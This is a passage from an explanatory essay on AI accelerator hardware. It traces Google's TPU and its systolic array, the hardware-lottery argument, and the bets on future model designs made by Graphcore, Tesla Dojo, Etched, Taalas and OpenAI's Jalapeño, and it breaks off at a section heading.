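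They also trained a network about six times as large, with 11.2 billion weights, on 16 servers in roughly three days. It did slightly worse than the smaller one, scoring 86.5% on faces and 69.4% on cats, compared with 88.2% and 73.0%. They concluded that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

AlexNet, also from 2012, needed even less hardware. Training it on 1.2 million labelled photographs took five to six days on two GTX 580 GPUs with 3 gigabytes of memory each. Its developers expected faster GPUs and larger datasets alone to improve results, and they were right. Within a few years, researchers cut the error rate in the main image-recognition contest from 26% to 3.5%.

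### Why Google ordered a chip

Google's engineers had discussed special hardware since 2006, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). For years they chose not to build it, because only a few of Google's programs could have used it and the spare capacity of its data centres could run those almost for free.

Google changed its mind in 2013, when it was starting to use neural networks for speech recognition. It forecast that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres, which would be very expensive with ordinary processors. It therefore started an urgent project to build a chip for inference that would do 10 times as much work per dollar as a GPU, and bought GPUs for training.

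Google's team first tried FPGAs, but found that they could not compete with the GPUs of the time. It then designed, verified and built a custom chip and installed it in data centres, all within 15 months. To save time, the engineers put the chip on a card that plugged into existing servers, and left out circuits for skipping zeros and many energy-saving features. At 10% load, the TPU still used 88% as much power as at full load.

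In July 2016, three types of neural network made up about 95% of the TPU's work:

- Fully connected networks, in which every neuron in a layer receives all the outputs of the layer before, accounted for 61%.
- LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, accounted for 29%. A recurrent network processes a sequence such as a sentence one step at a time.
- Convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to many small patches of an image, accounted for 5%.

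Chip researchers were mostly working on convolutional networks, the smallest of these groups. At a leading computer architecture conference in 2016, all nine papers on hardware for neural networks dealt with them. A chip that ran only convolutional networks would have been useless for about 90% of Google's demand.

### How a systolic array multiplies

The TPU's central component is a systolic array, a grid of cells. A two-by-two array is enough to show how it works. Suppose the input matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weight matrix has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

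Each cell stores one weight, with 5 and 6 in the top row and 7 and 8 in the bottom row. The first column of inputs (1, then 3) enters the top row from the left. The second column (2, then 4) enters the bottom row one clock tick later. At every tick, a cell multiplies the input it receives by its weight and adds the sum from the cell above. It then passes the new sum down and the input to the right.

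| Tick | Top left (5) | Top right (6) | Bottom left (7) | Bottom right (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 | |
| 3 | | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = 43 | 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4 × 8 = 50 |

The sums that leave the bottom row form the answer, a matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The one-tick delay ensures that each input meets the right sum from above.

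A program that fetched both numbers for each of the eight multiplications would read memory 16 times. The array reads each of the four weights and four inputs once, for a total of eight reads. The saving grows with the size of the grid. The TPU's grid has 256 rows and 256 columns, so each input is read once and used in 256 multiplications. In a 2025 talk, *Architectures for the AI Era*, Jouppi said this cuts energy overhead more than 10-fold. Systolic arrays date from the 1970s, but mainstream chip designers had largely forgotten them.

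The small example wastes half of the grid's capacity, because four cells could do 16 multiplications in four ticks. A longer stream of inputs reduces this waste. With 1,000 rows, the same grid takes 1,002 ticks and is busy 99.8% of the time. The TPU's 65,536 cells run at 700 million ticks per second, so they can do 92 trillion operations per second, counting each multiplication and addition separately.

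### What Google fixed and what it left open

The TPU's circuits are built around one operation, multiplying tables of low-precision numbers, but they don't determine which network the chip runs. The chip has about a dozen instructions, and the main ones read data, read weights, multiply, apply a simple function to the results and write them back. Programmers set the number of layers in a network, their sizes and their weights. They write the network in TensorFlow, Google's software library, and can run much the same code on a GPU.

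Jouppi and colleagues wanted the chip to suit the networks of 2015 and later as well as those of 2013. That mattered for machine translation because Google Translate still used statistical tables of phrases when the project started. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes how neural networks then abruptly ended a decade of progress with that method. By July 2016, the TPU was running part of Google's neural translation system. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo also used the TPU.

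The engineers did have to guess how few bits each number could have. They chose 8-bit integers, but let the chip handle 16-bit integers at half or a quarter of the speed. Google's Hot Chips tutorial *Cloud TPU Codesign* (2019) calls the 16-bit option "insurance" and notes that mostly LSTMs used it.

The size of the grid was another guess, and a bigger grid would not have been better. One LSTM uses tables with 600 rows and 600 columns. A 256-wide grid processes such a table in nine pieces, which takes 18 microseconds. A 512-wide grid needs only four pieces, but each takes four times as long to load, for a total of 32 microseconds.

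### Speed and energy

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU, which Google's data centres also used in 2015. These are the figures per chip:

| | Haswell CPU | K80 GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second | 1.3 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 92 trillion (8-bit) |
| Power when busy | 145 W | 98 W | 40 W |
| Data from main memory per second | 51 GB | 160 GB | 34 GB |
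| Average speed on Google's mix of networks | 1 | 1.9 | 29.2 |

On this mix, the TPU was about 15 times as fast as the GPU. A TPU server did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a GPU server, or 25 to 29 times as much excluding the host computer's power.

Response-time limits explain much of the GPU's poor performance. For one network, the developers required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the K80 could process only 16 requests at a time, which held it to 37% of its top speed. The TPU could process 200 at a time and reached 80% of its own top speed.

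The speedup also varied widely around this average. The TPU was 71 times as fast as the CPU on one convolutional network, but only 1.2 times as fast on one LSTM, where the GPU did equally well. Slow memory limited the TPU. To keep its grid busy, it has to do about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps for every byte of weights it reads. One fully connected network did only 200, so it could reach at most 15% of peak speed (200/1,350), and its measured speed was 13% of peak.

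The type of memory used in the K80 would have made the TPU about three times as fast, but the engineers had no time to add it. Google understood the algorithm well, but some people there misjudged how the chip would be used. In 2014 they expected it to process requests in large batches, which reuse each weight more often, but application developers cared more about quick answers.

The comparison favours the TPU in some ways. The CPU used longer numbers than the TPU's 8-bit ones. In the one case the team tested, 8-bit code made the CPU about 3.5 times as fast. A similar gain on all six networks would cut the TPU's advantage in performance per watt over the CPU from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. Nvidia soon sold a GPU, the P40, that could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half the TPU's peak. Part of the TPU's lead therefore came from using 8-bit numbers, which GPU makers could adopt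 too. But even a much smaller lead would have been valuable to a company that otherwise faced doubling its data centres.

### From inference to training

In late 2014, while the factory was making the first TPU, the team realised that Google's researchers were short of computing power for training. Jouppi recalls that people thought a training chip would be too complicated to build. The team built one anyway and limited the risk by inventing as little as possible.

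The second TPU's number format, for example, had worked in Google's software before anyone built it into a chip. The software stored 32-bit numbers in 16 bits by cutting off the last digits, which preserved their range but not their precision. The second TPU multiplied numbers in this format, now known as bfloat16. Researchers could move a model between CPUs, GPUs and TPUs and get the same results.

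Later TPUs had to cope with a large change in the networks themselves. Google has published these shares of TPU use:

| Type of network | July 2016 | April 2019 | February 2020 | October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, including recommendation systems | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| Recurrent, including LSTMs | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| Convolutional | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |

The figures for 2016 and 2020 cover only inference, those for 2022 only training, and those for 2019 both, so they don't form a single trend. Still, the biggest change was clearly the rise of transformers, which did not exist in 2016, made up about 28% of inference in early 2020, and accounted for more than half of training by late 2022. Google could keep using TPUs because most of a transformer's running time also goes to multiplying matrices.

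Google did have to revise the design. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Patterson, 2021) includes the lessons that networks grow quickly and that new kinds of network change the workload. Some inference tasks also turned out to need floating-point numbers, which the first TPU's integer multipliers couldn't handle. Google kept building new chips, so it could correct that assumption in a later one, which a project with money for only one chip couldn't have done.

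### The eighth generation

Google announced its eighth generation of TPUs in April 2026. *Our eighth generation TPUs*, by Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, introduced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. A single system can connect 9,600 of the training chips. In November, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more systems in the same generation. In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed all four as "coming soon", and the newest generally available TPU was the seventh-generation Ironwood.

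Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs. Google Cloud also names the video company Lightricks and the self-driving company Nuro as customers that train on them, and the trading firm Citadel Securities uses Ironwood TPUs for financial research. Google has kept GPUs too, and in April it announced new machines with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips alongside the TPUs.

The newest chips are built on more assumptions about the AI design than the first TPU was. Vahdat explains that Google sized the 8i's on-chip memory for reasoning models, which must store intermediate results for all the text so far. The engineers worked with Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, so they had a good idea of what the models needed, but they still had to predict demand several years ahead. Both chips can run other kinds of work, but less efficiently.

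### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that neural networks took so long to succeed largely because the available machines didn't suit them. Researchers had invented backpropagation by the 1960s and combined it with convolutional networks in 1989, but most of the field did not accept deep neural networks until about two decades later. CPUs were bad at the many parallel multiplications these networks need, and so was the special hardware built for Lisp and logic programs. Large networks finally became practical by luck, on GPUs that had been designed for graphics.

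Engineers did build machines for neural networks in the 1990s, which seems to weaken the argument that having good hardware early might have saved the field many years. Jouppi and colleagues describe a machine called SPERT-II, which researchers used for speech recognition from 1995. Its custom chip trained networks 20 times as fast as a workstation of the time.

That wasn't enough, probably because neural networks needed far more computing power. If ordinary processors doubled in speed every two years, they became about 360 times as fast between 1995 and 2012, and AlexNet's developers still needed GPUs. At that rate, a 20-fold gain in 1995 was worth less than nine years of waiting. Researchers in the 1990s also lacked large collections of labelled images. Hooker adds that neural-network chips of that period had no shared software and no mass market to fund the next version. Unlike the Lisp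 machine companies, the builders of these chips had chosen the right AI design, but their chips still did not bring the breakthrough.

The same history raises problems for the software-first strategy. Small prototypes made neural networks look less promising than they were. The strategy also looks good in hindsight because gamers had paid for the development of a fast parallel chip that researchers could buy for a few hundred dollars. A different AI design may have no such market.

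Hooker also worries that chips made for today's networks will hold back the next idea. Her example is capsule networks, which recognise objects from different angles by representing how their parts fit together. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which don't accelerate some of the operations they use, so experiments with them take longer than experiments with standard networks. Capsule networks have not caught on, but that may simply be because they are worse. Hooker concedes that it's hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

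Commercial pressure makes the problem harder to avoid. By an estimate that Hooker cites, a chip is profitable only if it is used for more than three years, so designers concentrate on networks that customers already use. AI researchers in turn adjust their networks to the chips, as Coates and colleagues did with their blocks of neurons. Hardware was probably also one reason transformers displaced recurrent networks so quickly. A recurrent network has to process a sentence step by step, whereas a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits GPUs and TPUs.

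In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) of Google DeepMind sees both advantages and dangers in the hardware lottery. The lottery can speed up progress by concentrating researchers on ideas they can already test, as happened after AlexNet. But Yazdanbakhsh shares Dally's worry that new forms of attention could make existing chips obsolete, and wants custom chips to remain programmable after manufacture.

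A software-first team still faces this risk once its prototype has a custom chip, because any rival design then has to compete with a program running on hardware made for it. But by then the team at least knows that its design works, while a hardware-first team may lock itself into one that doesn't. How much either team loses also depends on what is built into the chip. The TPU was built for matrix multiplication, so it remained useful when recurrent networks gave way to transformers. Some companies have since designed chips that can run only transformers, and these would be useless after a similar change.

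Researchers can also reduce the risk by continuing to study methods that run badly on today's hardware. Saphra and colleagues recommend this to language researchers, because neural translation overtook the older method only when suitable hardware arrived. Small experiments on a CPU are cheap, and even if they can't show how well a new method would work at full scale, they can show which operations a faster chip would need to support.

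## Graphcore, Dojo, Etched and Taalas: bets on what future models would need

Four other projects made more specific bets about future models than Google did with the TPU:

| Project | What the hardware assumed | What programmers could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Graphcore's IPU | Models fit in memory on the chip and involve irregular calculations | Almost everything |
| Tesla's Dojo | Training on video from cars justifies its own chip | Almost everything |
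| Etched's Sohu, as planned in 2024 | The best models remain transformers | The weights, size and details of a transformer |
| Taalas's HC1 | One particular model stays useful | Small additions to its weights, and how much text it handles |

### Graphcore's independent cores

Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles founded Graphcore in Britain in 2016. The Bow version of its chip, the intelligence processing unit (IPU), has 1,472 cores, and each can run six programs of its own, whereas GPU cores work in groups that follow the same instruction (Graphcore, 2023). Jon Peddie Research's *Graphcore's IPU doing well at SoftBank* explains that each IPU core has its own small memory instead of sharing one, and works on the data there until all the cores stop, exchange results and start again. A core that finishes early has to wait for the others, but between stops the cores can do quite different things.

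This suits sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, because a core can skip the zeros that a GPU would multiply. It also suits networks that process graphs, whose links are scattered like those in OpenCog's searches. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2024), a US government computing centre, listed its Graphcore machine as the one to use for such irregular work.

Graphcore's other bet was on on-chip memory. Bow has 0.9 gigabytes of it, about 600 kilobytes per core, and Graphcore put the memory's combined speed at 65 terabytes per second. The external memory of Nvidia's A100 GPU delivered 2 terabytes per second. Bow could therefore read the weights of a model that fitted on the chip about 32 times as fast.

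When Graphcore announced this amount of memory in July 2020, The Next Platform (2020) considered it enough for large models. It was enough for BERT, Google's language model from 2018, whose larger version has 340 million weights that take up 680 megabytes at two bytes each. But OpenAI had just published GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes and would fill 389 of the new chips, not counting intermediate results. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes per weight, because it also stores corrections and running averages, so training GPT-3 would have filled more than 3,100 chips.

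When a model doesn't fit in the chip's own memory, software can copy data in from ordinary memory attached to the chip, according to Graphcore's *IPU hardware overview*. Graphcore's *Building large models on IPU* adds that the copying happens in the background while the cores calculate, and that the same software can coordinate systems of 128 or 256 chips. But this avoids a delay only if the calculation takes at least as long as the copy. The links between Bow chips carry 320 gigabytes per second, about 1/200 of the speed of the on-chip memory, so a model that outgrew one chip lost much of the benefit of that fast memory. Large transformers also spend most of their time on big, regular matrix multiplications, which GPUs already did well.

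The IPU struggled even with small models, though. SemiAnalysis' *Graphcore Looks Like A Complete Failure In Machine Learning Training Performance* found in 2021 that it was slower than the A100 and worse value, even with hand-tuned programs and twice as much silicon. Graphcore's benchmark entries were BERT and ResNet-50, an image network from 2015, so the later growth of language models can't explain the result. SemiAnalysis also criticised Graphcore's software at every level. Turing Post blames the strength of CUDA, Nvidia's GPU programming system, which most AI researchers already used.

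Graphcore also ran short of money. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports sales of $2.7 million and a pre-tax loss of $205 million in the 2022 financial year. insideHPC's *SoftBank Acquires AI Chip Company Graphcore* (2024) says the company cut a fifth of its staff and closed its operations in Norway, Japan and South Korea.

The Japanese investment group SoftBank bought Graphcore in July 2024. Reported prices range from $400 million (EE Times, cited in Shilov's *Troubled AI Processor Developer Graphcore Finds a Buyer*, 2024) to over $600 million (Semafor's *SoftBank acquires UK chipmaker Graphcore as it pushes into AI*, 2024). Investors had valued the company at $2.8 billion in 2020, and the sale returned less than the nearly $700 million they had put in, according to Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024). Graphcore still operates under its own name, and Turing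 Post reports that SoftBank invested another $457 million in it in 2026.

The change in AI design clearly hurt Graphcore, and it may be one reason so few customers bought its chip, the IPU. But the IPU could run transformers, and Nvidia was ahead on price, speed and software before models became too big for the IPU. So Graphcore might well have failed even if models had stayed small.

### Tesla's Dojo

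Tesla presented the D1, its own training chip, in August 2021. It had 354 cores with 1.25 megabytes of memory each, about 440 megabytes in all. Tesla joined 25 chips into a tile that could do 9 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, and joined tiles into larger grids. The main memory was at the edges of the grid, so programmers had to keep data moving between the chips, much as on Graphcore's machines. The cores were programmable, so the D1 could in principle train any neural network.

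Tesla wanted Dojo to train its self-driving networks, which learn from huge amounts of video. It never relied on the D1 chip alone. The first Dojo combined D1 chips with Nvidia GPUs, according to BusinessGhana's *Elon Musk confirms shutdown of Tesla Dojo an evolutionary dead end*. In January 2024, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called the project a long shot.

In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Tesla was closing Dojo. Weeks earlier, Musk had said he expected a second Dojo cluster to operate at scale in 2026. Musk explained that Tesla shouldn't divide its resources between two very different chip designs. He said Tesla's next chips for cars and robots, AI5 and AI6, would be excellent for inference and "at least pretty good for training". He wrote that the second Dojo was "an evolutionary dead end" once all plans converged on AI6.

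Tesla's chip team had also shrunk. eWeek's *Tesla Ends Dojo Supercomputer, Focuses on Next-Gen AI Chips* reports that about 20 Dojo engineers had already left and founded a rival company, DensityAI, and that the project's head, Peter Bannon, was leaving. The Decoder's *Tesla has shut down its Dojo supercomputer project* adds that Tesla would now get most of its computing power from Nvidia and AMD.

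Neither Musk's reasons nor the departures involve a change in AI design. A more likely cause is that Tesla had too few Dojo chips to spread the development costs over. If a chip costs $300 million to develop and goes into 1.5 million cars, it adds $200 to the cost of each car. The largest Dojo system Tesla announced in 2021 had 3,000 D1 chips, so the same sum would add $100,000 to the cost of each chip. A separate training chip was hard to justify when an inference chip was also adequate for training.

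Even in August 2025, Musk was open to a successor to Dojo. Grabien's *Tesla winds down Dojo supercomputer effort* quotes a post in which he suggested putting many AI5 or AI6 chips on one board and added, "One could call that Dojo 3, I suppose." In January 2026 Musk announced that Tesla would restart work on Dojo 3 because the AI5 design was in good shape, and he later said it would be for AI computing in space. TechSpot's *Tesla shuts down Dojo supercomputer project* reports that manufacturing was planned to start at the end of 2026 for AI5 and in 2027 or 2028 for AI6, so a Dojo made from these chips is probably still some way off.

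### What Etched wanted to leave out

In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the founders of Etched bet that transformers would take over AI. By 2024 the Californian start-up was promoting a chip called Sohu that would run only transformers. It would handle language models such as Llama and image generators that use transformers, but not convolutional or recurrent networks, the recommendation systems behind Instagram's advertising, or the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2. Etched wrote that its chips would be "useless" if another AI design replaced transformers.

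In return, Etched expected to fit far more arithmetic on the chip. A chip that always carries out the same sequence of operations needs little circuitry for deciding what to do next. Etched calculated how much room this would free:

1. An Nvidia H100 has 528 matrix units with 512 multiply-and-add circuits each, or about 270,000 in all.
2. Each circuit takes about 10,000 transistors, for a total of 2.7 billion.
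3. The whole H100 has 80 billion transistors, so only about 3% of them multiply matrices.

Etched exaggerated when it attributed most of the other 97% of the H100's transistors to programmability. At six transistors per bit, the H100's 50-megabyte cache alone takes 2.4 billion transistors, nearly as many as the multipliers, and a transformer chip also needs fast memory. Idle circuits take up space but use little energy, so Etched's transistor count is compatible with Dally and colleagues' low estimate of the energy a dedicated chip could save. If heat rather than space limits a chip, filling the freed space with multipliers doesn't help much.

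Etched predicted that Sohu would keep its multipliers busy over 90% of the time, compared with about 30% on a GPU. It also predicted that a server with eight Sohu chips would process over 500,000 tokens per second with the 70-billion-weight Llama model and replace 160 H100s. Etched received its first chips from the factory only in 2026, so these figures were projections.

They also depended on how people use language models. Etched assumed requests with 2,048 tokens of input and 128 of output. The chip would process the full input of one request together with the next output token for 127 others. Processing that batch takes 304 trillion operations and requires reading 212 gigabytes of weights and stored results, or over 1,400 operations per byte. Nvidia's H200 can do only about 206 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so arithmetic is the bottleneck and more multipliers would help.

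But if answers are as long as questions, as they often are with models that reason at length, a batch with 127 output tokens has only about 127 input tokens. It needs about 36 trillion operations for at least as much data as before, which is at most 168 operations per byte. At that ratio, memory is the bottleneck even on the H200, and a chip with more multipliers would leave them idle. Larger batches would raise the ratio somewhat, but they take more memory and slow down each reply. A change in how people use transformers could therefore weaken Etched's case even if the design of the models stayed the same.

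### What Etched shipped

Etched presented different hardware in the summer of 2026. In a July press release, Etched (2026) called it "architecture-agnostic" and said it was running DeepSeek and Qwen as well as Mamba, which isn't a transformer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Etched raises $700M at a $21B valuation led by Jane Street*, writes that Etched had spent years "shaking off its original premise".

Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) no longer emphasises wasted space. It says AI chips often sustain less than half their peak speed because they slow down to avoid overheating. Etched therefore runs its multipliers at under half the usual voltage. The energy a circuit needs to switch rises with the square of the voltage, so half the voltage means a quarter of the energy. Circuits switch more slowly at low voltage, so the chip needs more of them. Etched also lets the chips in a cluster share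 a pool of fast memory, so that models generate answers faster. Both features would help many kinds of neural network.

Etched (2026) reports that it shipped its first rack in July to Jane Street, a trading firm, and has contracts worth more than $1 billion. The first version of the chip worked, which is unusual. But the project was expensive. In 2024 Etched put the cost of a custom chip project at $50–100 million, and by August 2026 it had raised $1.9 billion, though that money also pays for production and later generations of the chip.

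There is little independent evidence of the hardware's performance. In Etched's *From Zero to One* (2026), Jane Street says it tested the chip and is "pleased with the early results", but gives no numbers. Stanciuc points out that Jane Street had already invested in Etched, and it also led the latest funding round. According to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *AI芯片初创公司Etched估值达210亿美元* (2026), Etched claims that some communication between its chips takes 700 nanoseconds, compared with about 4,000 on Nvidia's Blackwell, though communication is only part of the work. eWeek's *Etched's AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026) noted at the start of July that Etched had released no third-party benchmark results. Etched's August announcements included none either, and its 2024 promise of 500,000 tokens per second has still not been tested publicly.

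### Taalas: one model in the wiring

Former AMD and Tenstorrent chip designers founded Taalas in Toronto in 2023. The start-up built a single model into its HC1 chip. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that the HC1 runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from mid-2024 with 8 billion weights.

A GPU that writes text for one user has to read every weight of the model for each token. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 16 gigabytes per token, so an H200, whose memory delivers 4.8 terabytes per second, can write at most 300 tokens per second. Taalas reports over 17,000 tokens per second on the HC1. A chip that fetched its weights from memory would have to read 272 terabytes per second to match that speed. The HC1 doesn't fetch them because the weights are part of its circuits. The path that data take from one operation to the next is also built into the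 circuits, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026).

Fixed weights can also make multiplication simpler. In binary, multiplying by 4 only moves the digits two places to the left, which takes wires but no logic. Multiplying by 5 also takes an addition, and multiplying by 0 takes no circuitry. But the HC1 has only 53 billion transistors, or 6.6 per weight, so many weights must share the same arithmetic circuits. The weights wouldn't fit in ordinary on-chip memory, which would take 18 transistors for each 3-bit weight. Permanent storage can be much denser because it doesn't have to be rewritable.

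Taalas also had to compress the model, so the HC1 combines 3-bit and 6-bit weights. A 3-bit weight can have only 8 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit one. Taalas acknowledges that the compression makes the model somewhat worse than on a GPU, and a contractor who worked on it writes in *Taalas HC1*, published in kaitchup, that it clearly affects quality. Taalas says it chose its own 3-bit format because the industry had no standard for such short numbers when the project began, and that its second-generation chips use a standard 4-bit format.

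The same contractor gives speeds on the same model of about 2,000 tokens per second for Cerebras and 600 for Groq, two other makers of inference chips. The HC1 is therefore more than eight times as fast as its nearest rival. Taalas measured its own speed and Nvidia's, but anyone could try the chip through a public chatbot. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, found it so fast that a video would have looked like a screenshot. However, the figures are for a single user, which is the case that suits GPUs least.

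Customers can adjust the model with low-rank adapters, small tables of extra weights whose output the chip adds to that of the fixed weights. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 16.8 million entries, while a typical adapter for it might have 131,072, less than 1% as many. An adapter can adapt the model to a style or a specialised task, but it can't turn Llama 3.1 into a much more capable model.

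The HC1 appeared in February 2026, 19 months after the model it runs. Willison inferred from this gap that new chips must take a long time, but Taalas spent part of it developing the basic chip. Taalas says it needs to change only two layers of the chip for a new model, so the factory can prepare the rest in advance. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* puts the time from model to silicon at two months, less than fabrication alone usually takes. Taalas planned to put a mid-sized reasoning model on the same platform, which would be a better test of the two-month figure than the HC1.

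In August 2026 AMD agreed to buy Taalas for an undisclosed sum and said the deal still needed regulators' approval. According to Futurum, AMD wants to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. A hard-wired small model could, for example, draft text quickly for a larger model on a GPU to check. The small model's age would then matter less, because the larger model would correct its mistakes.

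### How much the transformer has changed

Etched argued in 2024 that GPT-2 and Llama 3, released five years apart, had nearly identical designs and differed mainly in scale. This is broadly right, since both models stack many similar layers, each with an attention step followed by a feed-forward step that processes each token separately. But developers have changed both steps since 2017, along with the number formats they use.

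In attention, the model compares each new token with stored keys for the earlier tokens, and uses the results to combine another set of stored numbers, the values. In the original transformer, several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own keys and values. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 has 64 heads that share eight sets, which cuts storage from about 2.6 megabytes per token to 0.33, or from 262 gigabytes to 33 for a 100,000-token text. DeepSeek's V2 model (2024) instead compressed the keys and values into a shorter list of numbers. Its V3.2 (2025) also picked out the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens and ignored the others. That saves a lot of arithmetic but requires scattered reads from memory, which are less suited to a chip designed for large, regular blocks.

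The feed-forward step has changed even more. In a mixture of experts, each layer has many feed-forward networks, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. It needs about 1/18 of the arithmetic of an ordinary model of the same size, but just as much memory. It also has to send tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts. At the HC1's density, V3 would fill 84 chips, and most of their weights would be idle at any moment.

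Number formats have become shorter. Developers usually trained early transformers with 32-bit numbers and later moved to 16-bit ones. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, and in 2025 OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss with most weights in 4 bits.

Rival designs are also in use, mostly in combination with attention. Mamba, like the language model that researchers adapted for Loihi 2, uses a fixed-size memory instead of attention. IBM's Granite 4.0 models (2025) include versions with nine Mamba layers for every attention layer, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) uses a related method in three of every four layers. Text diffusion produces many tokens at once and refines them in several passes, but the best-known commercial example, Inception's Mercury, still uses a transformer. The companies with the strongest models publish little about their designs, so outsiders can't tell how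 far those models have moved from the standard transformer.

Some chip makers have moved towards the transformer, which Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) calls the most dominant family of algorithms. Extropic makes chips that compute with random signals and had mainly worked on other kinds of model. It has now adapted transformer-like models to its Z1 chip, although it still expects its hardware to lead to a new kind of model eventually.

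The makers' descriptions suggest how well each chip could have coped with these changes:

| Change | Graphcore IPU | Dojo D1 | Sohu, as planned | Taalas HC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights, same design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Small additions only |
| Shared or compressed keys and values | Yes | Yes | Probably | New chip |
| Attention to selected tokens | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | New chip |
| Mixture of experts | Yes, but the weights overflow the chip | Yes, but the weights overflow the chip | Probably | Many new chips |
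| 4-bit weights | Saves memory, not arithmetic | Saves memory, not arithmetic | Unclear | New chip |
| Mamba layers | Yes | Yes | No | New chip |

Graphcore's chip and Dojo could run almost anything, yet both projects got into trouble, so flexibility was clearly not enough. Taalas has the least flexible chip, but it can survive the end of transformers if it can hard-wire their successors, provided customers keep using one model long enough to pay for its chip.

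Sohu was more exposed to a change in AI design, and even a partial change would have hurt it. Suppose a chip runs transformer layers 20 times as fast as a GPU, a GPU has to run all the other layers, and every layer takes the same time on a GPU. If one layer in ten isn't a transformer layer, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/20), or 6.9. With three unsupported layers in every four, as in Qwen3-Next, the speedup falls to 1.3. Etched therefore had good reason to support other designs even though transformers were still dominant.

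## OpenAI's Jalapeño: a chip designed around models already in use

OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño, runs trained language models. Unlike the transformer-only chip that Etched first planned, it leaves most details of the model's design open. Its designers knew their task unusually well because, when they started, OpenAI was already serving well over 100 million ChatGPT users on hardware it had bought or rented. According to OpenAI (2026), the designers worked from the kernels and serving software the company used every day, as well as its plans for future models.

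### From first hiring to first deployment

OpenAI's count of nine months runs from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months, because they start with the hiring of the team. The two figures are compatible:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the chip team |
| Early 2025 | The nine months of design begin |
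| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | Tests on finished chips begin |
| June 2026 | OpenAI and its partner Broadcom unveil the chip |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes the first test results |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
| 2027 | Production grows, with most chips due late in the year |

The project runs about 30 months from the first hiring to the planned deployment, which is within the 18 to 36 months a new leading-edge chip usually takes. Google had its first TPU working in data centres after 15 months, but that chip was much simpler.

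The first version of Jalapeño worked well enough to run large models. By August a revised version was already in the factory, and Shan and colleagues expect it to do about 25% more work per watt.

Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reports that OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of systems in place in 2026. In September, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that the company could ship significantly more AI chips than it forecast, but that he wasn't sure customers would deploy them on time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). OpenAI published more about Jalapeño's circuits in November. As of early December, there seems to be no public report that deployment has begun.

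### Why moving data takes so long

A language model handles a request in two phases. During *prefill* it processes the prompt and can work on thousands of tokens at once. During *decode* it writes the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires another pass through the weights and the stored keys and values (the KV cache).

According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, Jalapeño can do 13.4 quadrillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers and read 15.4 terabytes per second from its main memory. These figures show how differently the two phases use the chip:

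1. The chip can do about 870 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.
2. One byte holds two 4-bit weights. For each token, every weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so a byte provides four operations.
3. The chip therefore has to process about 218 tokens together to keep its multipliers busy.

A prompt of 8,000 tokens easily provides enough work to keep the chip's multipliers busy. But when the chip generates an answer for a single user, they can be busy less than 0.5% of the time. Serving many users together helps because the chip can use each weight it reads for all of them, though it still has to read a separate KV cache for each user.

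Chips also lose time waiting for one another. DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion weights per token, or about 18.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Eight Jalapeño chips, the number in some of OpenAI's early tests, could read this in 0.15 milliseconds, but OpenAI's shortest reported time per token for this model is 1.43 milliseconds. Much of the difference probably comes from fixed delays, for example when chips exchange partial results after each layer.

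### Keeping the data close

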